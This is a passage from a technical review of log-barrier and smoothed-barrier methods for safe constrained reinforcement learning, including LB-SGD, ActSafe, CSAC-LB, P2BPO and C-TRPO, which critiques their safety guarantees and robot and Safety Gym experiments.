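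All three algorithms explored safely. With a well-chosen step size, IPO converged faster than LB-SGD and got closer to the optimal reward, because LB-SGD's adaptive steps are more conservative. But IPO's step size was tuned by hand, and larger steps could break the limits. On a real machine, finding out which steps are too large would itself involve violations. LB-SGD needs no such search if the designer can compute M, as was possible here.

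After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD ended about 0.02 from the limit and RPG-PD about 0.5. Ni and Kamgarpour conclude that LB-SGD is more sample-efficient, but it used 3,000 episodes per update and RPG-PD used 800, for totals of 12 million and 3.2 million episodes on a very small problem.

Even 3,000 episodes is far fewer than the theory requires. Ignoring constant factors and logarithms, I get a batch size of about 10¹¹ episodes per update from the paper's safety result for t = 100 and γ = 0.7, even with the most favourable value of r. So the guarantee did not formally cover the experiment. The paper also reports that any of the algorithms, including LB-SGD, may occasionally produce an infeasible policy. Its remedy is to return to an earlier policy, collect more episodes there and take a smaller step.

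### Planning inside a learned model

An agent can avoid most of these samples by learning a model of its environment and training in it. Simulated episodes require no real samples, so the agent can use large batches near the limit. The step rule then keeps the model's predicted cost within the budget, but the real cost may still exceed it if the model is inaccurate.

Usmanova and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They took LAMBDA, an agent that learns a model from camera images, and replaced its augmented Lagrangian optimizer with LB-SGD. The policy network had about 588,400 weights. Each agent first trained on an easy version of the task with a large goal area, which gave it a safe starting policy, and then on a version with a smaller goal. They ran three robots with five random seeds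 each.

After the switch, the Lagrangian agent's cost rose rapidly on all three robots because the agent had to learn a new multiplier. The LB-SGD agent stayed within its limit and ended with slightly less reward. CPO, trained separately on each version, finished over the limit on every robot, after 10 million steps for two and 100 million for the third. The results are cost curves over training and don't include a count of violations. The code raises any slack estimate below a small positive number to that number, so it treats a policy that has crossed the limit as if it still had a little slack.

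CERL, the algorithm from As and colleagues described in the section on starting policies, also protects against model error by evaluating each policy under the worst of several models. It beat two methods on safety, but one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward in one of the three tasks. As and colleagues credit much of the safety to LB-SGD, but write that a theoretical guarantee is practically impossible in this setting because nobody can realistically satisfy the optimizer's assumptions.

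### ActSafe

A cautious agent may also never find out that a better policy is safe, because it only collects data near the policies it already trusts. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) addresses this by splitting training into two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the task and earns reward for visiting states where its models' predictions differ, while the worst-case predicted cost has to stay within the budget. The new data brings the predictions closer together, so more policies pass this safety test. In the second stage, the agent maximizes the task reward under the same test.

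ActSafe's theorem says that an idealized version of the algorithm is safe in every episode with probability 1 − δ and finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. It assumes a set of safe starting policies, normally distributed noise, and dynamics that a Gaussian process (a statistical model that reports its own uncertainty) can represent. The number of episodes in the theorem grows at least as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. Neither the theorem nor the experiments closest to it use a barrier. On two small control tasks with Gaussian process models, ActSafe used a large fixed penalty and incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the average model without the worst-case test was unsafe.

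The neural version adds the barrier, using LB-SGD to optimize a policy with 750,000 weights inside an ensemble of learned models. The agent approximates the worst-case cost by adding a multiple of the models' disagreement to the predicted cost, and the designer tunes the multiple.

On Safety Gym, each run lasted 5 million steps with a budget of 25 per episode. The first 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, were a warm-up in which the agent did not have to be safe. After that, ActSafe broke the limit much less than LAMBDA, CPO and BSRP-Lag, though it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. On three harder tasks with sparse rewards, it violated the constraint only once, in the goal-reaching task. The warm-up qualifies this result, because on a real robot those 200 episodes would need a supervised setting or a simulator.

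The most useful experiment for judging the barrier replaces LB-SGD with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian and keeps the rest of ActSafe. Starting from the same warm-up data, the Lagrangian version exceeded the cost limit during training, while LB-SGD had far fewer unsafe episodes. This suggests that the optimizer improves safety beyond what the cautious model provides. Part of the gap may come from the barrier leaving some of the budget unused, so a Lagrangian agent with a lower budget would be a fairer comparison.

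In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one environment and then moved to one with different motor gears and floor damping. Without both LB-SGD and the penalty for disagreement, it did not always stay safe after the move.

### What Adam and neural networks break

Usmanova and colleagues prove safety for plain gradient steps whose length obeys the rule, but most neural policies are trained with Adam. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. With a typical learning rate of 0.0003 and 588,400 weights, that step has a length of about 0.23. In the table above, the rule allows 0.167 at a slack of 1 and 0.0024 at a slack of 0.01. Clipping the gradient does not help much, since Adam largely undoes the change in scale.

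Adam also has momentum, and with its usual settings the latest gradient makes up only a tenth of the direction, while the rest comes from earlier gradients. A policy that was moving toward the limit can keep moving toward it for several steps after the barrier gradient reverses.

PPO creates another problem because it takes many steps on one batch, while the theorem assumes a fresh measurement of the slack before each step. If the agent measures once and then takes two steps that each use half of the measured slack, no slack is left.

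One fix addresses all three problems, because the smoothness inequality holds for a step in any direction. The agent can let Adam make all its steps on a batch, then treat the total change in the weights as a single step. It computes the slope of the cost along that change and scales the change down if it is longer than the rule allows. This needs no extra episodes. The safety argument still holds, but the convergence theorems no longer apply because they assume steps along the barrier gradient.

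The other broken assumptions are harder to repair. A network with ReLU units has kinks where its gradient jumps, so a finite M may not exist. Usmanova and colleagues used a smooth activation function, ELU, but smoothness alone does not determine the value of M. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest estimating M from the second derivatives of the return in sampled episodes. This estimate is for the current policy, but the rule needs a bound that holds along the whole step.

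Learned critics and models bias the cost estimates, and the bias has no known bound. The assumption that, near the limit, some direction lowers the cost at a useful rate can also fail. Usmanova and colleagues regard it as satisfied by definition when there is only one constraint, but it also requires the cost gradient to stay clearly above zero near the limit. The gradient may be close to zero there if the network has become almost deterministic.

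## Using a smoothed barrier when the limit may be crossed

A neural policy trained on noisy cost estimates will probably cross its limit at some point, and the plain log barrier is undefined there. A smoothed log barrier is logarithmic while the policy has slack and becomes linear just before the limit. The penalty and its gradient are then finite for every policy, so the agent can start over the limit and return after a violation. However, a large enough reward outweighs a finite penalty, so the agent may still favor a policy that violates the constraint.

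### A logarithm that ends in a straight line

Let z be the cost minus the budget, which is the slack with its sign reversed. The smoothed barrier with strength t is

ψ(z) = −(1/t) log(−z) if z ≤ −1/t²

ψ(z) = t z − (1/t) log(1/t²) + 1/t otherwise,

and the agent subtracts it from its reward objective. The two pieces meet at z = −1/t². There the term t z equals −1/t and cancels the +1/t, which leaves −(1/t) log(1/t²), the same value as the logarithm. The slope of the logarithm is −1/(t z), which equals t at that point, and t is also the slope of the line. The line is therefore the tangent to the logarithm at the join.

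With t = 10 the join is at −0.01 and the slope beyond it is 10.

| Cost minus budget | Plain penalty | Plain weight on cost | Smoothed penalty | Smoothed weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 0.46 | 10 | 0.46 | 10 |
| −0.001 | 0.69 | 100 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.56 | 10 |
| 0.1 | undefined | undefined | 1.56 | 10 |

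The smoothed barrier has the same effect as capping the penalty weight at t. In the risky-action problem with t = 20, an untrained policy at x = 0.5 gets a weight of 20 instead of the plain formula's −0.17, so it moves back towards the limit. It still settles at x = 0.15, because the slack there is 0.05 and the smoothed barrier replaces the logarithm with a straight line only when the slack is below 0.0025.

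The point where the logarithm switches to a straight line depends on the units of cost. With a budget of 25 and t = 10, the line starts at a cost of 24.99, which is too close to the limit to distinguish from it with any realistic batch of episodes. If the designer first divides all costs by the budget, the line starts at 24.75 in the original units and its slope is 0.4 instead of 10. A value of t from another paper is therefore of little use unless the costs are on the same scale.

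### The formula's origin in image segmentation

The formula comes from supervised learning. In *Constrained Deep Networks*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) trained networks to outline objects in images that had few or no labelled pixels. Constraints replaced the missing labels. One required the predicted region to be within 10% of the object's true size, and another kept its centre within 20 pixels of the true centre along each axis. Each training image had its own constraints, and finding network weights that satisfy all of them is a hard constrained problem. Phase I was therefore impractical, and the plain barrier had no feasible starting point.

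Kervadec and colleagues raise t by a constant factor as training goes on, as in the classical barrier method. They also carry over the m/t bound on the gap between the solution's value and the best possible value. Each constraint contributes its implicit multiplier times its slack to this gap. On the logarithmic part of the function, this product is exactly 1/t. On the linear part, the multiplier is t and the slack is less than 1/t², so the product is below 1/t. The bound applies only to feasible solutions, and they acknowledge that it needs convexity, which a deep network doesn't provide. They also call the function twice-differentiable, but its second derivative drops from t³ to zero where the two parts join. A first-order optimizer such as Adam doesn't use the second derivative, but a Newton solver would.

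Their comparison scored overlap with the true region, with 1 as a perfect score. On synthetic images with a size and a centre constraint, the extension scored 0.945, against 0.798 for a modified Lagrangian method and 0.005 for the standard one. On prostate scans with many constraints derived from bounding boxes, it scored 0.813 and every competing method tested scored zero. With a single size constraint the gap was much smaller, 0.823 against 0.790. This fits their explanation that the constraints compete. A penalty that is zero inside the limit has no gradient once a constraint is satisfied, so fixing one constraint can break another. The barrier still has a gradient on satisfied constraints, which helps keep them satisfied.

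Their problem was easier than a CMDP because they could compute every constraint exactly from the network's output and because a violation during training harmed nobody.

"Smoothed" can also describe the constraint rather than the barrier. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) replaces the constraint with its average over nearby settings of the weights, drawn from a ball of radius ν, which rounds off kinks. If the cost changes at a rate of at most L, the averaged cost differs from the real one by at most νL, and for d weights the gradient of the averaged cost changes at a rate of at most √d L/ν. The barrier is still a plain logarithm that goes to infinity as the averaged cost reaches its limit, and the method needs a safe starting point. It aims to keep every measurement during learning within the limits, whereas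 this section covers cases where the limit may be crossed.

### CSAC-LB's loss

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, applied the linear extension to an off-policy agent, CSAC-LB. (This is not the team of Zhang, Shen and colleagues, who proposed the exterior penalty.) CSAC-LB builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past transitions in a buffer and keeps learning from them, whereas PPO discards its data after each update. SAC trains a critic Q_r(s, a) to predict the future reward after action a in state s. It then trains the policy, or actor, to choose actions with high predicted reward, with a bonus for randomness.

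CSAC-LB adds a safety critic, Q_c(s, a), which predicts the discounted cost that follows from taking a in s. Training moves Q_c(s, a) towards

c + γ Q_c'(s', a'),

where c is the recorded cost, s' is the next state, a' is an action that the current policy would take there, and Q_c' is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The actor minimizes the average, over states from the buffer and its own actions in them, of

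α log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + ψ*(Q_c(s, a)),

where α sets the size of the randomness bonus. SAC-Lagrangian, the method that CSAC-LB modifies, has λ Q_c(s, a) in place of the last term.

The function ψ* is not quite the smoothed barrier. Zhang and colleagues worried that the barrier's small gradient inside the limit would hold the policy back, so they removed it:

ψ*(Q_c) = ψ( max(0, Q_c − d) − 1 ).

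While Q_c is below d, the argument is −1 and both the penalty and its gradient are zero. Above d, the penalty follows the logarithm and then the line. With the paper's setting of t = 2, the weight on cost is 0.5 just over the limit, 1 at an overshoot of 0.5, and 2 from an overshoot of 0.75 onwards. The method is therefore an exterior penalty with a curved start, and it does not slow a policy approaching the limit from below.

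The preprint also describes the penalty as growing exponentially with the violation. It grows in a straight line from an overshoot of 0.75.

### A limit on the critic's value

A CMDP limits the cost averaged over episodes, but CSAC-LB applies its penalty to each sampled state and action before averaging. This changes the answer in the risky-action problem, where Q_c is 1 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. With a budget of 0.2 and t = 2, the risky action gets a penalty of 0.79 and the safe one gets none. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the agent's objective is x − 0.79x, where x is the probability of taking the risky action. This is largest at x = 1, so the agent always takes the risky action. If that action had a reward of 0.7 instead of 1, the agent would never take it. The correct policy takes it a fifth of the time, but the agent doesn't learn this policy because the average penalty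 is proportional to x.

This effect is weaker in longer tasks, because Q_c already averages over everything that can happen after the action. The constraint then acts as a soft limit on the expected future cost from each state in the buffer. This can be stricter than a budget on average episode cost, since a state next to an obstacle can exceed d even when that average is low. It can also be looser, because the buffer contains states that only older policies visited, and a few dangerous states count for little among many harmless ones. The limit also applies to discounted cost. A cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps, but its discounted sum with γ = 0.99 is only about 2.5, so setting d = 25 allows about ten times the intended cost.

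The smoothed barrier also depends on an accurate cost critic, because the agent gets no penalty for a dangerous action if the critic puts its cost just under d. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* attributes constraint violations in off-policy methods to biased estimates of cumulative cost and exploration that ignores cost. In the journal version of the CSAC-LB paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train two cost critics and use the higher prediction. If the critics' errors were independent and as likely to be high as low, the higher prediction would be too low a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a single critic. Two networks that learn from the same buffer probably share many of their errors, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

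The preprint states without proof that if the problem is feasible and t is above 1, the gap between the constrained optimum and the penalized one is at most zero. This cannot hold in general for a finite penalty. Suppose the budget is zero and the risky action has reward 3 and cost 1. The best reward within the budget is 0. With t = 2, the penalty for the risky action is 1.19, so the penalized optimum takes that action every time and has a value of 1.81.

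### How CSAC-LB performed

Zhang and colleagues compared CSAC-LB with three versions of SAC over five random seeds: SAC with a fixed penalty of −30 for breaking the constraint, SAC-Lagrangian, and WCSAC, which limited the average of the worst half of cost outcomes instead of the overall average.

The first task was PointGoal1 from Safety Gym, with a cost of 1 for each step in contact with an obstacle. Fixed-penalty SAC and WCSAC had the fewest violations, but only because they never learned to leave the starting position. SAC-Lagrangian learned the task about as well as CSAC-LB and then got worse. Collisions were rare in its data, so its multiplier drifted to nearly zero and the agent stopped accounting for the constraint. CSAC-LB has no multiplier to drift, and its performance did not degrade over the 3 million steps. This is the paper's best evidence for using a fixed penalty function instead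 of a learned multiplier.

In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, had to use little energy while keeping its speed between 80% and 120% of a target. The cost was how far its speed was outside this range, plus 10 if the robot fell.

| Method | Target 0.375 m/s | Target 0.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with fixed penalty | learned a reasonable gait | accelerated at once and fell |
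| WCSAC | learned a reasonable gait | some runs stopped early with numerical errors |
| SAC-Lagrangian | stood still | stood still |
| CSAC-LB | walked | galloped |

The preprint describes SAC-Lagrangian's policy as conservative, but under the task's cost function, a robot that stands still is outside the speed band and incurs a cost of 0.3 per step at the lower target and 0.72 at the higher one. Standing still avoids the large penalty for falling but violates the speed constraint at every step.

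The team then copied the trained policies to a real A1 without further training. Only the CSAC-LB policy walked. It could not push off with two legs and accelerate as it had in simulation, because the simulator did not model the robot's rubber feet well. The test is good evidence that the policy was robust, but it gives little evidence about budgets, because the reported outcome was whether the robot walked, not the cost it incurred.

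Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent with no prior knowledge has to violate the constraint, because a network cannot predict where the unsafe region begins until it has seen examples from inside it. They therefore don't aim for safe exploration. Their argument is reasonable for an agent that starts from random weights and learns only from a collision signal, but it doesn't apply to an agent with a trusted controller or a usable simulator. The abstract of the journal version refers to constraints "during both training and deployment", a more ambitious goal than the preprint's.

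### P2BPO, a penalty that leaks inside the limit

Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, which they presented at AAAI in 2024, start from an exterior penalty and smooth its corner. PPO maximizes the reward surrogate minus

(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)),

a function known as softplus. Here x is the overshoot that the surrogate predicts for the new policy, multiplied by 1 − γ. For a policy well inside the limit the penalty is almost zero, and for one well outside it is almost x. Near the limit a little of the penalty leaks inwards, which is why they call the barrier permeable. A smaller β makes the leak wider.

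The weight on cost is the slope of softplus, 1/(1 + e^(−βx)). With β = 10, γ = 0.99 and a budget of 25 on discounted cost, the weight is 0.08 for a policy with no cost, 0.5 at the limit and 0.92 at a cost of 50. The weight never reaches 1, and the ideal multiplier in the risky-action problem is exactly 1, so the agent always gains by taking more risk and ends up at x = 1. The agent would stay within the limit only if the ideal multiplier were 0.5 or less.

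The paper also defines an adaptive penalty parameter χ, which rises in proportion to the violation and falls when the cost is under the limit, as a Lagrange multiplier does. Using χ would remove the ceiling of 1, but it appears only in an earlier, unsmoothed version of the penalty and in the pseudocode's update step. An implementer has to add it to the final objective, and the result is a Lagrangian method whose penalty has a smoothed corner.

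Dey and colleagues prove that the penalized optimum is at most m ln(2)/β worse than the constrained one, where m is the number of constraints. The proof treats a point with zero gradient as a global optimum, the same gap as in IPO's theorem. Even where the bound holds, it applies to the objective, not the cost. In the risky-action problem with β = 10, the penalized optimum has a value of 0.19997 and the constrained one 0.2, well within the bound, but the penalized policy's cost is five times the limit. The proof therefore doesn't support the abstract's claim that it ensures the constraints hold with high probability.

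The experiments are more convincing. Each algorithm trained for 15 million steps on eight tasks with three seeds, always with a cost limit of 25. The table gives reward and cost over 128 test episodes.

| Task | IPO, reward / cost | PPO-Lagrangian, reward / cost | P2BPO, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 1175 / 54 | 983 / 2.4 | 992 / 4.4 |
| Humanoid Run | 4210 / 0 | 1496 / 0 | 4632 / 0 |
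| Ball Circle | 734 / 32 | 675 / 17 | 728 / 25 |
| Car Circle | 1276 / 41 | 1223 / 22 | 1275 / 25 |
| Point Goal | 22 / 37 | 15 / 20 | 12 / 27 |
| Car Goal | 24 / 42 | 14 / 21 | 15 / 22 |
| Point Button | 12 / 77 | 4.2 / 26 | 3.8 / 24 |
| Car Button | 6.6 / 143 | 0.7 / 41 | −0.2 / 24 |

Dey and colleagues report that, on seven of eight tasks, P2BPO earned the most reward of any method that stayed within the cost limit. One of the seven is Humanoid Run, where all nine methods had zero cost, so the task didn't test whether they could meet the limit. On Car Button, P2BPO's reward was slightly negative, so it met the limit without doing the task. IPO, the method with an unsmoothed logarithm, exceeded the limit on every task except Humanoid Run.

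β was set by binary search. On Humanoid Run, the cost rose and fell in waves with β = 1 and jittered near the limit with β = 100, while β = 10 and β = 15 both worked well and gave similar results.

### Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization

Yang and colleagues use the linear extension unchanged, writing τ for t. Unlike CSAC-LB, their method applies it to the surrogate estimate of the average cost over episodes, so the constraint is the usual CMDP budget and the barrier starts pushing the cost down before it reaches the limit. Each update maximizes the barrier objective within a trust region, and the first policy doesn't have to be feasible. They abbreviate the method to PCPO, which is also the usual name for the older projection-based constrained policy optimization. P2BPO's results include the older method.

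The new element is a bonus for exploring near the limit. For each constraint, the agent receives an intrinsic reward, one that the algorithm generates itself, equal to a gate times

softmax( b × |A_C(s, a)| / ((1 − γ) × max(|z|, ε)) ).

Here A_C is the cost advantage, z is the predicted cost minus the budget, b is a scale factor and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gate is a sigmoid function of a₁d − a₂|z|, where the designer sets a₁ and a₂. It is close to 1 when the policy is near the limit on either side and falls toward 0 as the policy moves away.

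The bonus is meant to favor behavior that stays feasible. But its formula takes the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that sharply raises the cost gets as large a bonus as one that sharply lowers it. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues stated that the bonus applies only when the policy's direction reduces cost. The AAAI version has a new gate and omits this rule, though it still says that the bonus does not reward unsafe deviations. An implementer should restore the rule.

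The bonus also adds a term to the bound on the duality gap, which becomes m/τ plus the sum over constraints of the bonus's scale times its largest value. Since the algorithm sets the scale in inverse proportion to that largest value, the extra term is a roughly fixed fraction of the largest objective value, and increasing τ does not remove it. According to another proposition, from any initial policy, the method's total violation falls below that of Lagrangian methods by a margin that grows without limit. This cannot be true when the budget is so loose that the Lagrangian agent never exceeds it, because a total violation cannot be negative.

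The main experiment trained four simulated robots to move under a speed limit, with six seeds each. The cost limit was half the cost an unconstrained agent incurs. EPO is a recent exterior-penalty method.

| Robot, cost limit | IPO, return / cost | TRPO-Lagrangian, return / cost | EPO, return / cost | Proactive, return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1096 / 247 | 1307 / 259 | 1119 / 218 | 1342 / 239 |
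| Walker, 333 | 3138 / 344 | 2785 / 295 | 2672 / 318 | 3572 / 313 |
| Ant, 465 | 3966 / 505 | 3444 / 467 | 2975 / 442 | 3752 / 449 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3835 / 476 | 3303 / 515 | 2680 / 429 | 3747 / 432 |

The proactive method finished 3% to 6% under the limit on all four robots. EPO also finished under the limit every time, so the barrier was not necessary for compliance, but the proactive method earned 20% to 40% more reward than EPO. IPO earned slightly more on Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the cost limit. It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the barrier, because the comparison meant to isolate it uses TRPO-Lagrangian, which lacks both the barrier and the bonus. As with IPO, a larger τ increased both reward and cost.

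### What the finite slope gains

Smoothing is most useful when the agent has no feasible starting policy. The smoothed barrier's gradient points back towards the limit from anywhere outside it, so the designer does not need a separate phase I to find a feasible policy. If the agent crosses the limit by accident, the barrier's full weight applies at the next update, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would take time to adjust.

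Smoothing also limits the damage from a noisy slack estimate, because the weight cannot exceed t. Unlike the shifted formula in CSAC-LB, the original still pushes the cost down somewhat when it is within the limit.

### What it gives up

The linear part of the smoothed barrier has a finite slope t, so like any finite penalty it keeps the agent within the limit only if t exceeds the ideal multiplier λ*. In the risky-action problem with a reward of 3 per unit of cost, the agent settles at x = 0.167 when t = 10 but takes the risky action every time when t = 2.

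With a smoothed barrier, lowering t strengthens the penalty inside the limit but weakens it outside, and when t is below λ* the penalty no longer enforces the limit. The classical schedule, which starts with a small t and raises it, has this problem in its early stages. A designer whose agent exceeds the limit should therefore raise t, rather than lower it as they would with a plain barrier, where a smaller t is always more cautious in theory. C3PO's penalty, covered in the next section, is also finite.

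The simplest repair is to stop using one number for two jobs. The designer can keep t for the logarithm and choose a separate slope W for the line, which then starts at a slack of 1/(tW):

ψ(z) = W z + (1/t) × (1 + log(tW)) for z > −1/(tW).

Setting W = t gives back the original formula. The designer still has to guess an upper bound on λ*, but can now choose a large W without weakening the barrier inside the limit.

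A large W can leave much of the budget unused when the slack is uncertain. Take the earlier example with a budget of 25 and a standard error of 3.35 in each cost estimate, with t = W = 20 and λ* = 1. In exact theory the policy settles at a cost 0.05 below the limit. With noise, the weight jumps to 20 in practically every update whose batch looks over budget, and is close to zero in most others. The policy settles where the weight averages 1, so about one batch in twenty looks over budget. That happens at a true cost of about 19.5, which leaves more than a fifth of the budget unused. Lowering both t and W shrinks the unused budget, and when both are about 1.5 the policy settles on the limit itself. Below 1.5 it settles over the limit, even though in exact theory any value above 1 is enough to keep it within the limit.

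As with OmniSafe's cap, the slope of the line and the noise then determine the average cost. The logarithmic part is useful only when the error in the agent's slack estimate is smaller than the distance over which the curve bends. This requires large batches or a t small enough to spread the curve out.

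## Building the barrier into the trust region

The log barriers described so far are part of the objective, so they move the optimum. In the risky-action problem with t = 20, the agent stops at x = 0.15, although the budget allows 0.2. C-TRPO, from Milosevic and colleagues, keeps plain reward as the objective and puts the barrier into the distance that limits each update. Near the cost limit, a small change in cost counts as a large distance. Updates therefore get smaller as the agent approaches the limit, but the objective gives it no incentive to stop short.

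### A distance that grows near the limit

TRPO, which C-TRPO extends, picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those within a distance δ of the current one. It measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(old probability / new probability) over the old policy's states and actions. A common value of δ is 0.01. C-TRPO uses a longer distance:

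D_C(old, new) = D_KL(old, new) + β × B(old, new).

The designer chooses the safety parameter β > 0. The barrier term B compares the old policy's slack s with the new policy's slack s', using a convex function φ called the generator:

B = φ(s) − φ(s') − φ'(s') × (s − s').

This is the gap at s between φ and its tangent at s', a construction called a Bregman divergence. With φ(x) = −log x it becomes

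B = s/s' − 1 − log(s/s').

When the current slack is 0.1, B is 0.31 for a move to a slack of 0.05, 6.7 for a move to 0.01, and 94 for a move to 0.001. B goes to infinity as s' goes to zero. The trust region contains only policies with D_C ≤ δ, so for any finite δ every policy in it has positive slack. An agent that starts within budget and always picks its next policy from the exact region therefore never exceeds the cost limit.

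The KL divergence in TRPO is a Bregman divergence over state-action frequencies, and it goes to infinity when the new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old one takes. TRPO therefore already has a barrier against probabilities of zero, and C-TRPO adds one against a slack of zero. The slack is linear in the state-action frequencies, so the combined function stays convex.

### Slowing the cost without pushing it back

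In practice the algorithm approximates the distance near the current policy by a quadratic function of the change in weights, with the matrix

H = F + β φ''(s) g_c g_cᵀ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, g_c is the gradient of the expected cost, and g_r is the gradient of the reward. The update moves along H⁻¹g_r. Working out the inverse gives

H⁻¹g_r = F⁻¹g_r − w F⁻¹g_c, with w = β φ''(s) (g_c · F⁻¹g_r) / (1 + β φ''(s) (g_c · F⁻¹g_c)).

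C-TRPO also subtracts a multiple w of the cost gradient. Unlike IPO's 1/(t × slack), w stays finite as the slack shrinks, and it approaches the value at which a small step leaves the cost unchanged. At the constrained optimum, g_r equals λ* g_c, where λ* is the ideal Lagrange multiplier, so w approaches λ*. The designer doesn't have to choose t, and no fixed margin of 1/(t λ*) remains.

Along this direction, the cost changes at the rate (g_c · F⁻¹g_r) / (1 + β φ''(s) (g_c · F⁻¹g_c)). The numerator is the rate without a barrier and the denominator is at least 1, so the barrier slows a rise in cost but never reverses it. IPO's agent moves away from the cost limit when its slack gets too small, but C-TRPO's agent only approaches the limit more slowly. The barrier also slows falls in cost, so an agent at the limit can get stuck there without the recovery rule described earlier.

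This helps when the reward is not concave. In the two-decision problem, where the reward is x², consider an IPO agent with t = 100 that starts at x = 0.02. The reward slope is 0.040 and the barrier subtracts 0.056, so the objective's slope is −0.016 and the agent moves back to x = 0. C-TRPO's step has the same sign as the reward slope, so its agent moves up towards x = 0.2.

### Safe in continuous time, and without bias

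With infinitely small steps, C-TRPO's updates become a smooth flow through policy space that Milosevic and colleagues call the constrained natural policy gradient (C-NPG). They prove that the set of safe policies is invariant under this flow, meaning that an agent that starts within budget stays there throughout. The proof requires the slope of φ to become unbounded as the slack goes to zero. (The paper has the slope going to plus infinity, which is impossible for a convex function. For both of its generators, −log x and x log x, the slope goes to minus infinity, which is enough.)

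In the risky-action problem with no barrier, the flow started at x = 0.1 crosses the limit of 0.2 at time 0.81, where time is the sum of the step sizes. The table gives the time at which the flow reaches each slack when β = 1.

| Slack | −log x | x log x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 991 | 5.4 |

The slack never reaches zero in either flow. It shrinks roughly as 1/time with −log x and exponentially with x log x, where it falls tenfold about every 2.3 units of time.

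A second theorem guarantees that the flow converges to a policy with the highest reward achievable within the budget. If several policies achieve it, the flow converges to the one closest to the starting policy, measured by D_C. No optimal policy meets fewer of the limits exactly.

The reason there is no bias is that the flow follows a central path. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, explain that when a flow of this kind solves a linear program, its position at time t is the solution of a regularized problem with strength 1/t. For C-NPG, the policy at time t maximizes

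J_R(π) − (1/t) × D_C(π, starting policy).

Training time therefore sets the barrier strength, and the barrier weakens as training goes on. This holds in the risky-action problem, where the slope of the generator function rises at a constant rate of 1 along the flow, which is the condition for maximizing that expression. Müller and Cayci also prove that, for problems without cost limits, the reward lost to entropy regularization shrinks exponentially in t, where earlier estimates gave only 1/t. The x log x column in the table shows the same exponential behaviour.

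These theorems have demanding conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every policy visits every state.
- Time is continuous, and the gradients and the slack are exact.
- The policy class is regular, which means that it can represent every policy, and that changing the weights can move the policy in every direction.

A softmax table with one weight per state and action is regular. The last condition lets the proof replace the weights with state-action frequencies, where the problem is linear. Müller and Montúfar prove that this replacement is valid for tabular softmax policies in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) and note that it fails for general parametrizations. The blind agent's policy class in the two-decision problem isn't regular. A neural network that has to generalize across a continuous state space isn't regular either, so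 neither theorem covers the robots in the experiments.

Milosevic and colleagues illustrate the theorem on a problem with two states and two actions. None of the trajectories from ten safe starting policies crossed the limit with either β = 0.01 or β = 1, and the larger β kept them further from it.

### What the practical update gives up

The exact distance contains s', the slack of a policy that the agent has not run. C-TRPO replaces s' with s − Δ, where Δ is the predicted rise in expected cost, computed from the old policy's data with the surrogate formula in the first section. If s − Δ is zero or negative, the distance is infinite.

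This substitution preserves the update direction. Milosevic and colleagues show that the surrogate and the exact distance have the same matrix H at the current policy. They differ for steps of finite length, and then the region may contain unsafe policies. The prediction ignores the change in which states the agent visits, and the paper bounds the resulting error by

√(2δ') × γ ε_c / (1 − γ),

where ε_c is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, and δ' is δ minus β times the barrier term. The barrier helps here, because an update that uses up most of its distance on the barrier can change its action probabilities only a little. But with δ' = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 14 ε_c. The paper measures expected cost as a discounted average per step. If no step costs more than 1, this average can't exceed 1, and the bound says nothing useful unless ε_c is below about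 0.07. CPO has the same bound with δ in place of δ'.

The slack s is also an estimate, so the barrier can enforce a limit in the wrong place. Suppose the true slack is 0.1, but a batch with unusually low costs gives an estimate of 2. With −log x, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the region then allows cost to rise by up to 0.27, which would exceed the true limit by 0.17.

The claim of "guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training" in Milosevic and colleagues' abstract is therefore true of the idealized update but not of the algorithm they ran, as they acknowledge in the body of the paper. *CSPO* reran C-TRPO and found that it exceeded the cost limit at the end of training on three of nine tasks.

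The theorems also don't cover C-TRPO's cost-only recovery phase, which can lower the final reward. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example with a budget of zero. The best policy enters a second state and takes a safe action there, which earns a reward at no cost. A policy that still acts randomly in the second state incurs cost there, and the quickest way to lower that cost is to stop entering the state. An agent that only minimizes cost therefore never becomes more likely to enter the second state, and if it starts by entering half the time, it can never earn more than half of the best reward. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the rest of the trust region for reward. C-TRPO could never start its barrier phase in this example, because no policy has positive slack on a zero budget. With a positive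 budget, the harm depends on how often the agent has to recover.

### The two generators

The paper allows any suitable generator and names −log x and x log x. The surrogate reverses the order of the two policies in the distance, which matters for one of these generators. Let u = Δ/s be the share of the slack s that an update would use.

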